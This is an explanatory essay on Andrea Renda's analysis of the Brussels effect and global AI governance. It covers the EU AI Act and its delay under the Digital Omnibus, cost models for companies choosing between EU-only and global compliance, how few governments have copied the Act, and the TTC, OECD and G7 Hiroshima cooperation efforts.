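# Andrea Renda on the Brussels effect and global AI governance

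## Renda's work, the Brussels effect and the AI Act

Andrea Renda is director of research at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, and writes about how governments regulate digital technology. Much of that writing concerns the European Union's awkward position of having the world's first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, while the companies that build the most advanced systems are mostly American or Chinese.

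Renda was involved in preparing the AI Act. According to *Andrea Renda*, a biography published by the think tank CEPS, Renda became its director in November 2023 and had earlier belonged to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the EU. In 2021 Renda led a study for the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support its assessment of the planned law. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) screened 408 position papers, compared what other governments were doing and estimated the cost of compliance. They found that no country had yet attempted a general AI law, and that the risks of AI depend heavily on how people use it. Renda also advised EU policymakers while they negotiated the text, according to the EU policy news outlet Euractiv.

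Renda also does diplomatic work. In 2019 CEPS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, founded the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI), which he co-leads with Cameron Kerry and Elham Tabassi of Brookings. According to Brookings, the forum brings outside experts together with senior officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and turns their discussions into reports. Renda has also directed an EU-funded project supporting the Trade and Technology Council, which the EU and the United States set up in 2021 to coordinate policy. He helped to prepare some of the European AI rules whose potential influence abroad he assesses.

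### How the Brussels effect works

Most discussion of how European rules spread abroad starts from the "Brussels effect", a term coined by Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia Law School. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the EU can set standards for global commerce without international institutions or other nations' cooperation. She restated the theory more briefly in *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014).

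Bradford claims that the EU influences the rest of the world the way California influences other American states. Companies that want to sell in California must meet its strict consumer and environmental rules, and many find it cheaper to make everything to the Californian standard than to run two production lines. Similarly, foreign companies follow European rules without any treaty or threat of sanctions. They would often prefer different rules, but giving up European customers would cost them more than complying.

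The Brussels effect requires five conditions. One is market size, by which Bradford means how much an exporter depends on Europe compared with its sales at home and elsewhere. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little influence on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but Korean and Japanese manufacturers sold many there and adapted.

A large market gives a jurisdiction little influence unless it also has regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write rules and the power to punish or shut out companies that break them. Bradford thought a lack of this capacity would limit the influence of the fast-growing Asian economies for some time. The EU has plenty of capacity in trade and competition policy, but far less in fields such as corporate tax, where its member states have kept their powers.

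The rules must also be strict. A company that wants to sell one product in every market has to satisfy its most demanding regulator, so a lenient rule never displaces a stricter one. Bradford traces Europe's strictness partly to the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act on reasonable grounds for concern before anyone has quantified the risk. This is a political preference, which can change. Until the 1980s the United States was stricter on consumer and environmental protection, and European companies adjusted to American rules.

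The fourth condition is that whatever the EU regulates cannot easily move away. In Bradford's account, the EU is powerful in regulating food, chemicals and privacy settings because the consumers live in Europe and stay there. Capital can move, so a European tax on financial transactions could push trading to other financial centres.

With these four conditions in place, the EU can make foreign companies obey its rules inside Europe. For the rules to go global, companies must also find it impossible or unprofitable to split their products or conduct by market. Bradford calls this non-divisibility, and it takes several forms:

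- **Legal.** A merger cannot go ahead in one country and fail in another. When the Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal was dead everywhere, although the American authorities had cleared it.
- **Technical.** Google had trouble isolating the data it collected in Europe, so it changed its practices worldwide.
- **Economic.** Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever the product was sold.

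Where companies can easily treat markets differently, the Brussels effect does not extend beyond the EU. Film distributors, for example, use region codes to separate DVD markets, and an employer can give its European staff the holidays that European law demands and give its staff elsewhere fewer. Bradford also gave a warning that matters for software: technical barriers to separating markets may not last, because strict rules give companies a reason to invent ways around those barriers.

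Matti Ylönen of the University of Helsinki concludes in *Reconceptualizing the Brussels Effect amidst the looming tech oligarchy* that outsiders can weaken three of the five conditions for the Brussels effect, but can do almost nothing about the size of the market or the immobility of consumers. Companies can hire away skilled officials, flood the lawmaking process with misleading submissions, or go to court to weaken the rules, and foreign governments can use trade policy to counteract them. On this account, the Brussels effect depends more on politics than a theory about markets might suggest.

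### The GDPR as the model case

Bradford separates two effects. In the de facto effect, companies apply EU rules outside the EU because a single product for all markets is cheaper or simpler. In the de jure effect, governments outside the EU adopt laws modelled on EU law. Bradford expects corporate behaviour to change first. Exporters that have already paid to meet the European standard then lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic competitors. The legal change may never follow, however, and in 2014 Bradford pointed out that much of global business followed European privacy rules while the United States kept its own.

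The usual example of both effects is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, the political scientist Ben Crum (2025) writes that large technology companies such as Apple and Google came to apply GDPR standards across their global markets, which is the de facto effect. The GDPR also inspired California's consumer privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020, which is the de jure effect.

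The GDPR is a good example of the Brussels effect, but it makes the theory look slightly stronger than it is. Crum notes that other countries wanted to meet the European standard so that data could keep flowing to and from the EU. Their governments therefore had a reason to act apart from any lobbying by exporters. Laws that resemble the GDPR may also protect people less than it does. Ylönen argues that companies have lobbied abroad for laws that keep the European form but dilute the content. Counting GDPR-style laws around the world therefore overstates how far European protections have spread.

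### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act sorts AI by the risk of its use. It bans the riskiest uses outright. The European Commission lists nine of these, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The Act does not regulate the lowest-risk uses, such as spam filters and video games. Chatbots and image or text generators fall in between, and their makers must let people know that they are dealing with a machine or machine-made content.

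The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, exam scoring, credit decisions, border control and policing, or as a safety component in products such as surgical robots. The provider, the company that puts such a system on the market, must assess and reduce its risks, use good data, keep logs and documentation, give clear information to the organisations that deploy it, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. Most of these duties had already been proposed in 2021, when Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of five requirements: training data, record-keeping, information, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy.

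The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, the large models that can do many tasks and that other companies build products on. These providers must follow rules on transparency and copyright. If a model is capable or widespread enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also assess and mitigate that risk. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these providers and can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines.

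Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers that place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". It also covers foreign providers and deployers when the output of their system is used in the EU. For example, the Act applies to a company in Toronto that uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Paris.

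This legal reach is different from the Brussels effect. The Act requires the Canadian company to comply when it works for the Parisian employer. The company can decide for itself whether to rank applicants the same way for an employer in Ohio, and Bradford's theory is meant to predict that decision.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply in stages, and the EU has since moved the most important stage. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as they now stand:

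| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and border control |
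| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys |

The duties for sensitive uses were due in August 2026 but were delayed by sixteen months. The official reason, given in the Omnibus's preamble, is that the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, as were the national bodies meant to supervise those companies, which made the burden heavier than expected. The Commission's first draft, from November 2025, would have let the duties begin earlier if the standards arrived earlier, but the final law has fixed dates.

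The delay is longer than it looks because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. A recruitment tool launched in autumn 2027 and left largely unchanged could stay outside the rules indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

Besides changing dates, the Omnibus added the ban on sexual deepfakes and gave the AI Office more power over systems built on general-purpose models. It also loosened some requirements. It extended the lighter requirements for small companies to somewhat larger ones, and it took machinery out of the Act's direct application, leaving the Commission to write equivalent requirements under the machinery rules. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure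 that staff understand it well enough.

Writing about the Commission's draft in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*, MacCarthy and Propp (2025) attribute the EU's retreat mainly to European fears that regulation was holding back European companies, and only in small part to pressure from the Trump administration. They quote Bradford as saying that, whatever one calls the package, the EU is "certainly moving away from the high water mark of regulation". In the 2014 article, Bradford argued that foreign governments could do little to restrain the EU's regulatory power and that any limits would probably come from within. Bradford was thinking of the euro crisis and a revolt by member states, not worries about falling behind in AI, but the Omnibus fits the prediction well enough.

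Because of the delay, no company has had to comply with the Act's high-risk duties as of December 2026. The bans and the rules for general-purpose models do apply, so researchers can already observe some responses to them. For high-risk uses such as hiring tools and credit scoring, any evidence of the Act's influence abroad can only come from companies and governments acting before the duties apply.

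The Council of the EU writes in *Artificial intelligence act* that the AI Act "could set a global standard in AI regulation", just as the GDPR did for data privacy. Bradford originally described the spread of European rules as largely an accidental by-product of building a single market, whereas Ylönen observes that European policymakers can make it a conscious goal. That intention does not create the conditions for the effect, but governments can also try to spread their rules by negotiating, joining or building institutions, or investing in the technology itself. Renda examines how, if at all, rules like these could come to apply outside Europe.

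## Can the EU market make AI rules global?

In March 2022, about a year after the Commission proposed the AI Act, Renda warned against relying on the EU's market to spread its digital rules. The warning appeared in *Beyond the Brussels effect* (2022), a policy brief for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a Brussels think tank close to Europe's social democrats. According to the FEPS summary, Renda found that the Brussels effect exists, but that public debate exaggerates it and that it may gradually erode. Renda concluded that the EU could not keep leading by making rules on its own, and would also need coalitions and a "semi-open" technology stack.

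One of Renda's reasons, as the FEPS analyst Justin Nogarede reports in *Digital strategic autonomy*, is that governments increasingly get better results by building rules into technical standards, or by controlling a whole technology stack as China is trying to do, than by passing traditional laws. Nogarede adds two examples. When European governments wanted contact-tracing apps during the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Alphabet could dictate how the apps would work because they controlled the phones' operating systems. The GDPR tells companies to collect as little personal data as possible, but the companies that run the infrastructure make money by collecting as much as they can, so non-compliance is widespread even in Europe. Companies that only partly follow a rule in Europe are unlikely to spread much of it abroad.

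Europe's shrinking share of the world economy is the most obvious reason to expect the Brussels effect to weaken. That share has fallen from more than a fifth to around 14 per cent in ten years, according to *China Is Building an Alternative to the Brussels Effect on Data* by IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan. In the Centre for European Reform's *In tech, the death of the Brussels effect is greatly exaggerated* (2023), Zach Meyers argues that the size of the economy is the wrong measure, because the most important importers set the rules of cross-border trade. Meyers says the EU takes about 30 per cent of the world's services imports, a share that has grown since 2012. Meta earns 22 per cent of its revenue in Europe, and Apple earns 24 per cent.

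Meyers's measure matches Bradford's definition of market size and is the better one here. But the figures only show that technology companies have strong reasons to stay in Europe. They could stay and apply European rules only to European customers.

### Donald Trump as the "best hope"

By August 2025 the AI Act was law, but Renda was still cautious about its influence. In an interview for *Europe's AI moment* (2025), a podcast and article from the Spanish think tank Funcas, Renda called the Act a very difficult piece of legislation and said that many other countries had been giving up on regulating AI while the EU worked on the law. The Act took six or seven years to make, and AI changed so much in that time that lawmakers had to rewrite entire sections. They added the rules for general-purpose models only after intense debate. Renda thought the result would be difficult to replicate elsewhere.

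Renda did see one thing in the EU's favour: "The best hope we have for the Brussels Effect right now is Donald Trump." Renda said the United States is deregulating so much that many companies and investors see the EU as a more stable and trustworthy place to develop AI. Renda does not think well-written regulation kills innovation, and said that both tech giants and start-ups want better rules, not fewer.

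This mechanism differs from Bradford's because it concerns where companies develop AI, whereas the Brussels effect concerns which rules they follow when they sell it. A start-up could move to Paris for its predictable laws and still sell a less restricted version of its product in Texas. Alex Engler, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), cites research suggesting that governments gain little by using clear rules to compete for AI companies, because relocating to the EU is expensive and the impact of AI regulation is hard to measure. Funcas's account of the interview gives no figures for companies or investors turning to Europe.

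Meyers makes a stronger case for the same conclusion in the Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025). The United States is unlikely to produce a rival to the European standard while it deregulates, so a company that wants a single rulebook has only one detailed option. But Meyers also expects Trump to be more willing than earlier presidents to retaliate against European rules. The EU has also become less predictable since then. The Digital Omnibus took effect only six days before the first of the duties it postponed were due to begin.

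Renda's remark is fairly consistent with the 2022 brief, which predicted that the effect would weaken. Three years later, the best prospect Renda could name was a foreign president's policy, which the EU does not control and the next president could reverse. Others at CEPS were more confident. A CEPS commentary (2025) published two days after the interview described EU rules as still often emulated by international organisations, partner countries and even China.

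### One product or two

Companies choose between one product and two largely on cost. The following example uses invented client numbers and yearly costs, but its structure follows Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a detailed early forecast of the Act's influence.

Suppose a company's software ranks job applicants for 50 employers in the EU and 200 elsewhere. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the company will need a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for keeping the product compliant. CEPS (2021) estimated that setting one up from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. The company must pay this to stay in the EU market whatever it does elsewhere, so the cost has no bearing on that choice.

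The company's choice does depend on two other costs. If it applies EU rules everywhere, it must also pay people to oversee the system and monitor its results for foreign clients. Say this costs €1,000 per client per year, or €200,000 for all 200. If it keeps a separate European version, it must build, test and document two products, say for €300,000 a year. Selling the European version everywhere therefore saves €100,000 a year, and job applicants in Ohio get European safeguards even though Ohio's law hasn't changed.

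In general, the company applies EU rules everywhere if

*nc* + *L* < *D*

where *n* is the number of foreign clients, *c* is the yearly cost of compliance for each of them, *L* is the profit lost because some foreign clients dislike the compliant product, and *D* is the yearly cost of keeping two versions. Fairly small changes reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Cost of one version everywhere | Cost of a separate EU version | Cheaper choice |
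|---|---|---|---|
| None | €200,000 | €300,000 | One version |
| Compliance costs €2,000 per client | €400,000 | €300,000 | Separate version |
| The company has 400 foreign clients | €400,000 | €300,000 | Separate version |
| Five foreign clients leave, each worth €30,000 in profit | €345,000 | €300,000 | Separate version |
| The company already builds a different model for each client | €200,000 | €50,000 | Separate version |

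The case with 400 foreign clients is relevant to Renda's prediction. The company is still in the European market, which has not shrunk, but growth elsewhere has made a separate version worth its cost. The Brussels effect could erode in this way even if Meyers is right that no large technology company can afford to abandon Europe.

*L* can also be negative. Siegmann and Anderljung think employers outside Europe might treat EU compliance as a sign of quality. The compliant product would then earn more, and the company would have another reason to sell it everywhere.

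The Brussels effect depends less on the total cost of complying with the Act than on how much of it a company pays once and how much it pays again for every client. Debate about the Act tends to focus on the total. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the Commission expected the Act to add 6 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing a high-risk system, while the study that Renda led in 2021 put the figure as high as 17 per cent.

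The cost of keeping two versions of a product depends on how early in development they have to diverge. If a European rule requires different training data, a company may have to train a second model. If the rule only requires an on-screen notice, the company can show it only to Europeans and change nothing else. Tesla similarly used a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in Europe to meet new driver-assistance rules, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

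Engler applied the same reasoning to hiring in a Brookings article. LinkedIn recommends candidates using data from one worldwide network, which it cannot easily divide by country, so Engler expected it to follow the Act everywhere. A developer that builds separate models for different employers, job openings and languages can more easily treat the EU differently, so Engler expected it to follow the Act fully only there and to choose which requirements to meet elsewhere. It might keep logs for every client, since the logging feature costs little to reuse once built, but outside the EU it might skip human oversight, which costs money each time.

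### What companies have done so far

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was likely for parts of the Act. They were most confident about products such as medical devices, whose makers tend to sell one version worldwide and would face huge costs to repeat their safety studies. They thought it unlikely for credit scoring, where markets are regional, and were unsure about hiring software. Engler's forecast was fairly similar, although he expected a limited effect overall, with the strongest influence on manufactured products and international platforms.

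They differ more on chatbots. Engler expected most websites to tell all visitors that they were talking to a machine, because a notice is easy to add. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure, because showing it only to Europeans is just as easy. The outcome therefore depends on whether customers outside Europe like the notice. The Act's transparency duties now apply, so this should be among the first disagreements settled.

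The forecasts for high-risk systems will take longer to check. For now, the best available figures come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Nearly half of those that cite the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, with more in the US than in any other country, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times. The article presents this as a global ripple effect.

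That reading is generous, because the Act applies to foreign companies that serve the EU, which gives them good reason to mention it in their disclosures whatever they do elsewhere. A better test would be what customers outside Europe get. For the GDPR, Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 study by Jeremy Colvin, which found that 58 per cent of popular websites gave Americans both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. That result supports Renda's view that the effect is real but exaggerated, because even in the model case many websites did not extend both rights.

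Companies' responses to other European digital rules are mixed too. In a 2023 article for the Centre for European Reform, Meyers notes that Apple dropped its own iPhone connector worldwide after the EU required a common charger. But Microsoft sold Windows without its media player only in Europe, and Meta kept its paid, GDPR-compliant versions of Facebook and Instagram there. Meyers explains the difference partly by what customers want. A company looks bad if it gives a useful change only to Europeans, but it has no reason to export one that users find annoying or pointless.

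Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2023 Meyers observed that firms threatening to do this usually backed down. In January 2025 the Centre for European Reform article reported a growing number of delayed or missing services, including Apple's AI features. Meyers still considered the main causes of the Brussels effect largely intact and blamed the problem on European lawmakers, who had passed more than a hundred digital laws in recent years, often in a hurry. In the 2022 brief, by contrast, Renda pointed to trends in global technology governance, which better-drafted EU laws would do little to change.

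Crum thinks that AI is a poor candidate for the de facto effect. Social networks are hard to divide by country because their users need to reach one another, but AI applications work more like plug-ins. Customers can replace one model with another, and intermediaries such as carmakers and software developers adapt models to particular uses and markets.

Crum's argument seems right for applications but less convincing for the large models they run on. Training such a model is expensive, and Meyers notes that it improves with more data and human feedback, which makes a separate European model unattractive. The developer therefore has good reason to apply an EU rule everywhere if the rule affects training. But if the developer can comply by filtering the model's answers in Europe, Crum's argument holds for the model too.

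### Few governments have copied the Act

The de jure effect is easier to check, because laws are public. After Trump's return to office, Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, looked for foreign versions of the AI Act and found few. Peru had passed two AI laws that echo the European approach, though analysts doubted it could enforce them. Bologa found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued.

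**Brazil** came closest among the larger economies. In late 2024 its Senate approved a bill that sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, says the bill was inspired by the AI Act and tries to strengthen the Act's protection of fundamental rights. Bologa reports that industry had weakened some of the high-risk provisions before the bill went to the lower house.

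**South Korea** passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024. The law uses European vocabulary such as risk and transparency, but the resemblance is limited. According to CEPA, developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with a ministry and need no outside audit. The largest fine is 30 million won, about €21,000, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. South Korea also left out the EU's bans and added tax breaks and research funding.

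**Switzerland** trades heavily with the EU but rejected the Act's approach in favour of targeted changes to its existing laws. **Norway** is incorporating the Act into its own law, but this is weak evidence for the Brussels effect because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members have agreed by treaty to take on the EU's single-market rules.

Almada reports that American lawyers describe Colorado's AI law as influenced by the EU. This fits Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction that the EU would have some influence on individual US states but very little on the federal government. They also thought the AI Act's high-risk requirements might become an international gold standard for responsible AI, which has not happened so far. Almada finds that China has largely followed its own path, but the CEPS commentary counts it among the countries that emulate EU rules.

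Bologa and Almada give several reasons why few governments have copied the Act. It combines product-safety checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law, which even European lawyers find hard to follow. Developers face high costs before they can sell anything. Many governments lack the experts to run such a system, and some prefer to write their own rules for reasons of sovereignty. Crum adds that the Act leaves much of its substance to later standards and codes, and that it regulates high-risk systems mainly through national authorities but general-purpose models from Brussels. A government that copied the Act would have to copy these institutions too. These points support Renda's judgement that the Act is difficult to replicate.

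There is also less evidence than expected that exporters lobby as Bradford predicted. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme, that anyone had shown to spread this way. Even when other countries copy an EU law, it may change little. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, but the directive produced little litigation in the EU itself, so the foreign versions may not have mattered much either.

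### Whether the Act should spread

In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) question whether the spread of European rules would be a success, as most of this debate assumes. The Act is supposed to protect fundamental rights, but it relies on the methods of product-safety law, which they consider too limited for the purpose. For example, a hiring tool can work exactly as its maker intended and still help an employer discriminate. Other countries would adopt the same weakness if they copied the Act.

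Almada and Radu's argument also casts doubt on whether the Act meets Bradford's condition of strictness. The EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so other governments could pass stricter laws in this area. Companies that complied with the AI Act would still have to meet those laws, which would make the European standard much less attractive as a single rulebook.

*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, describes EU-style digital rules in poorer countries as "regulatory imperialism" that raises costs, slows the adoption of technology and makes it harder for local firms to compete with Western ones. For AI, this is so far mostly a warning, because few countries have adopted anything like the Act. South Korea and Switzerland evidently felt free to choose differently, although smaller and poorer countries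 may have less room to refuse.

Crum proposes a different way for rules to spread, which the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin call experimentalist governance. Several governments face the same problem, none knows which rules will work, and no one is in charge. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and borrows what seems useful. The EU would influence others this way, but would also learn from them and revise the AI Act accordingly.

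South Korea's selective borrowing and Brazil's attempt to strengthen the rights provisions look more like this than like the Brussels effect. But the theory is hard to disprove, because it predicts that governments will converge on policies that work and diverge where their circumstances differ, which covers most possible outcomes. It also assumes that governments pay attention to results, and the AI Act's high-risk rules haven't produced any yet.

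In *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'*, a briefing note from December 2025, Kamath and Teevan (2025) argue that the effect is changing rather than dying. They note that other countries were already pushing back before the Digital Omnibus, and say the EU should move from dominating regulation to working in partnership with others. Renda made a similar recommendation in 2022. He wanted the EU to actively build coalitions, whereas in Crum's account governments can learn from one another without agreeing on anything.

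## Agreement among allies: the TTC, the OECD principles and the Hiroshima process

Renda had already helped to plan such a coalition. In October 2021, five months before the FEPS brief, the Forum for Cooperation on AI published *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, which he wrote with Rosanna Fanni of CEPS and Cameron Kerry, Joshua Meltzer and Alex Engler of Brookings. They argued that friendly governments could make their AI policies compatible without making them identical.

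This route has four steps. Governments first agree on principles, for example that AI should be transparent. They then agree on definitions, so that the same product counts as an AI system in each country. Standards bodies turn the principles into technical instructions, such as how to test a product for bias. Finally, companies use a common format to report what they do, and each government uses the information under its own law.

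Suppose the Toronto company that ranks job applicants for an employer in Paris also wins a client in Tokyo. The EU may impose legal duties on the product while Japan relies on voluntary guidelines. Unless both accept the same bias test and documents, the company has to test and document the product twice, and may have to build two versions.

This saving could weaken the Brussels effect. The hiring-software company with 200 foreign clients paid €200,000 a year to apply EU rules everywhere. If shared tests and paperwork cut the cost of a separate European version from €300,000 to €150,000, the company would keep two versions instead. Compatible rules make it easier for companies to follow different laws in different markets, so they have less reason to follow the EU's law elsewhere.

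### What the 2021 report proposed

Much of the 2021 report's case for cooperation is economic. Different rules can force developers to build several variants of a model and to store data in different ways, and these costs are hardest on small firms. Open markets would also help specialists. In one example from the report, a company combines a language model built in Canada, video analysis from Japan and network analysis from France in a single product.

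The other reasons include pooling data and computing power, and working together on problems such as climate change and pandemics. One is openly political. The authors wanted like-minded countries to defend democracy and human rights against "techno-authoritarian regimes", naming China as one.

The boldest proposal was that governments commit to coordinating with one another before adopting domestic AI policies. The timing was awkward because the Commission had published its draft AI Act six months earlier. The EU could still adjust the details, but it had already chosen to write a comprehensive law, which no other government in the forum had done.

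Other proposals asked less of governments:

- **A common definition of AI**, building on work at the OECD and neutral between technologies.
- **Shared criteria for audits**, which could create an international market for AI auditors.
- **A joint platform for regulatory sandboxes**, the schemes in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. With similar rules, a company might complete the process in one country and then sell in the others.
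- **A joint research project** on a global problem. Building a real system together would force governments to settle differences that they could otherwise leave vague.

Kerry and colleagues favoured developing technical standards through industry-led bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), over China's state-led approach. They wanted to involve China in this work to avoid having one set of AI standards centred on China and another on the West.

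The authors thought AI policy was new enough for governments to align it, and pointed out that both the EU and the United States had adopted a risk-based approach. This was a fair reading in 2021, but it assumed that Washington would stay interested in regulating AI, and Washington later lost interest.

### The OECD's principles and definition

The first two steps were largely complete before the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) began its AI work. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and updated them in 2024. Under the principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, and be transparent, robust and safe, and the organisations behind it should be accountable. The principles are not binding and are general enough for governments with very different laws to accept.

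The OECD's definition has had a more direct effect on law. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The AI Act uses almost the same words. A law's definitions determine which products it covers. If one country counted a simple scoring formula as AI and another did not, a shared test for AI systems would be of little use to the company selling the formula.

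### The TTC's short life

According to Wójtowicz's *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), the EU and the United States hoped the TTC would repair technology cooperation that had weakened during Trump's first term. European commissioners and American cabinet secretaries met about twice a year.

In December 2022 the TTC published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management. In it, both sides reaffirmed their commitment to the OECD principles and planned work on shared terminology, on standards and measurement tools, and on tracking AI risks. This was close to what Renda and his co-authors had recommended a year earlier, though on a smaller scale.

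In May 2023 the two sides announced a more ambitious plan, a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies. European officials wanted a stopgap because the AI Act was still years from applying. Renda took part in the discussions on the code, according to Euractiv.

The TTC never issued its own code. Its ministers met for the sixth time in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024 and reviewed their work on AI, 6G and semiconductors. They then paused for the EU and US elections, as Baccini reported in *The EU-US Trade and Technology Council bear fruit*, and have not resumed. The European Commission's *Welcome to the Trade and Technology Council Community!* describes the TTC as "no longer active", dates it to 2021–2024 and gives 30 September 2026 as the closing date for its online community.

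Wójtowicz considers the TTC's successes limited. Even Bernd Lange, a defender of the council who chaired the European Parliament's trade committee, told Table.Media that the most important thing about it was that it existed at all. Regular contact was useful after the standstill of Trump's first term, but it lasted only as long as both sides wanted it. The TTC had been the main forum for agreement among allies, the alternative to the Brussels effect. Trump, whom Renda later called the best hope for the Brussels effect, did not revive it in his second term.

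### From the TTC to the G7

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023, the same month the TTC announced its plan. They agreed guiding principles and a code of conduct that October, before the TTC stopped meeting. The G7 includes Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which were not in the TTC. Of the seven participants in Renda's forum, only Australia and Singapore are outside the G7.

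The code lists 11 voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Developers should assess and reduce risks before and after release, look out for misuse, and publish what their systems can and cannot do. They should also share information about incidents, guard against hackers and insiders, and help users to recognise AI-generated content where technically possible. Other actions concern safety research, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

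The G7 still needed a way to check whether companies were following the code. In March 2024 its digital ministers, meeting in Trento, Italy, asked the OECD to develop monitoring tools. Renda is listed on a separate but related text, the Italian government's *Trento AI Declaration*, which came out of an event on the future of the Hiroshima process. The declaration also lists 16 companies, officials from Japan, Italy and Canada, and one other think-tank researcher, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. It calls for continued work with the OECD on how to implement the code. The joint statement is short and general, but it shows Renda's public support for the process.

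The OECD tried out a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 2024 and opened the reporting framework in February 2025. Japan's communications ministry (2026), in *Guide to Participating in the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, counts 39 questions in seven sections:

| Section | What organisations report |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks | How they classify, test for and assess risks |
| Managing risks and security | How they reduce risks, check data, protect privacy and prevent attacks |
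| Transparency | What they publish about a system's abilities, limits and data sources |
| Governance and incidents | Their internal policies, staff training and records of incidents |
| Content authentication | How they tell users that they are dealing with AI or its output |
| Safety research | What they invest in making AI safer and reducing its social risks |
| Global benefits | Their projects on digital literacy and problems such as climate change |

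By 1 May 2026, 25 organisations had published reports. Nine were Japanese and seven were American, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others included the Indian technology company Infosys and a South Korean preparatory school. No Chinese developer took part. Meta did not take part either, although the Trento AI Declaration lists it as a participant.

The OECD launched a new version on 28 May 2026. The first version asked for free-text answers, while the new one mixes multiple choice with text. It also has separate questions for companies that build models, build applications or only use AI, and it takes account of AI agents. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral (OECD, 2026). Google and Anthropic had reported under the first version but were not on the OECD's list.

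By 2 October, 31 organisations had reported under the new version, according to *G7 Digital Ministers' Chair's Statement on Frontier AI Safety* (Akinai, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site. That is more than reported under the first version in over a year, but far fewer than had promised to.

### What a voluntary report is worth

The obvious objection to a voluntary code is that a company can decline to report, or report and then change its practices, without paying a fine. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, supports the Hiroshima process and belongs to its community of partner organisations, but told G7 leaders in June 2025 that "voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It called on them to turn the principles into enforceable law, according to its page *Hiroshima AI Process*.

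The OECD gave a partial answer when it announced the new version (2026), saying that reporting organisations "provide comparable information on their AI practices". If two developers answer the same question about testing for dangerous abilities, a customer or regulator can see which one does more. A company with a thin answer then has a reason to improve it, even though no law requires it to.

This reply was weak for the first version because free-text answers are hard to compare. In December 2025, G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. Multiple-choice questions should make it easier to compare what companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft say about their safeguards. But companies still describe themselves, and those with the worst practices can choose not to report.

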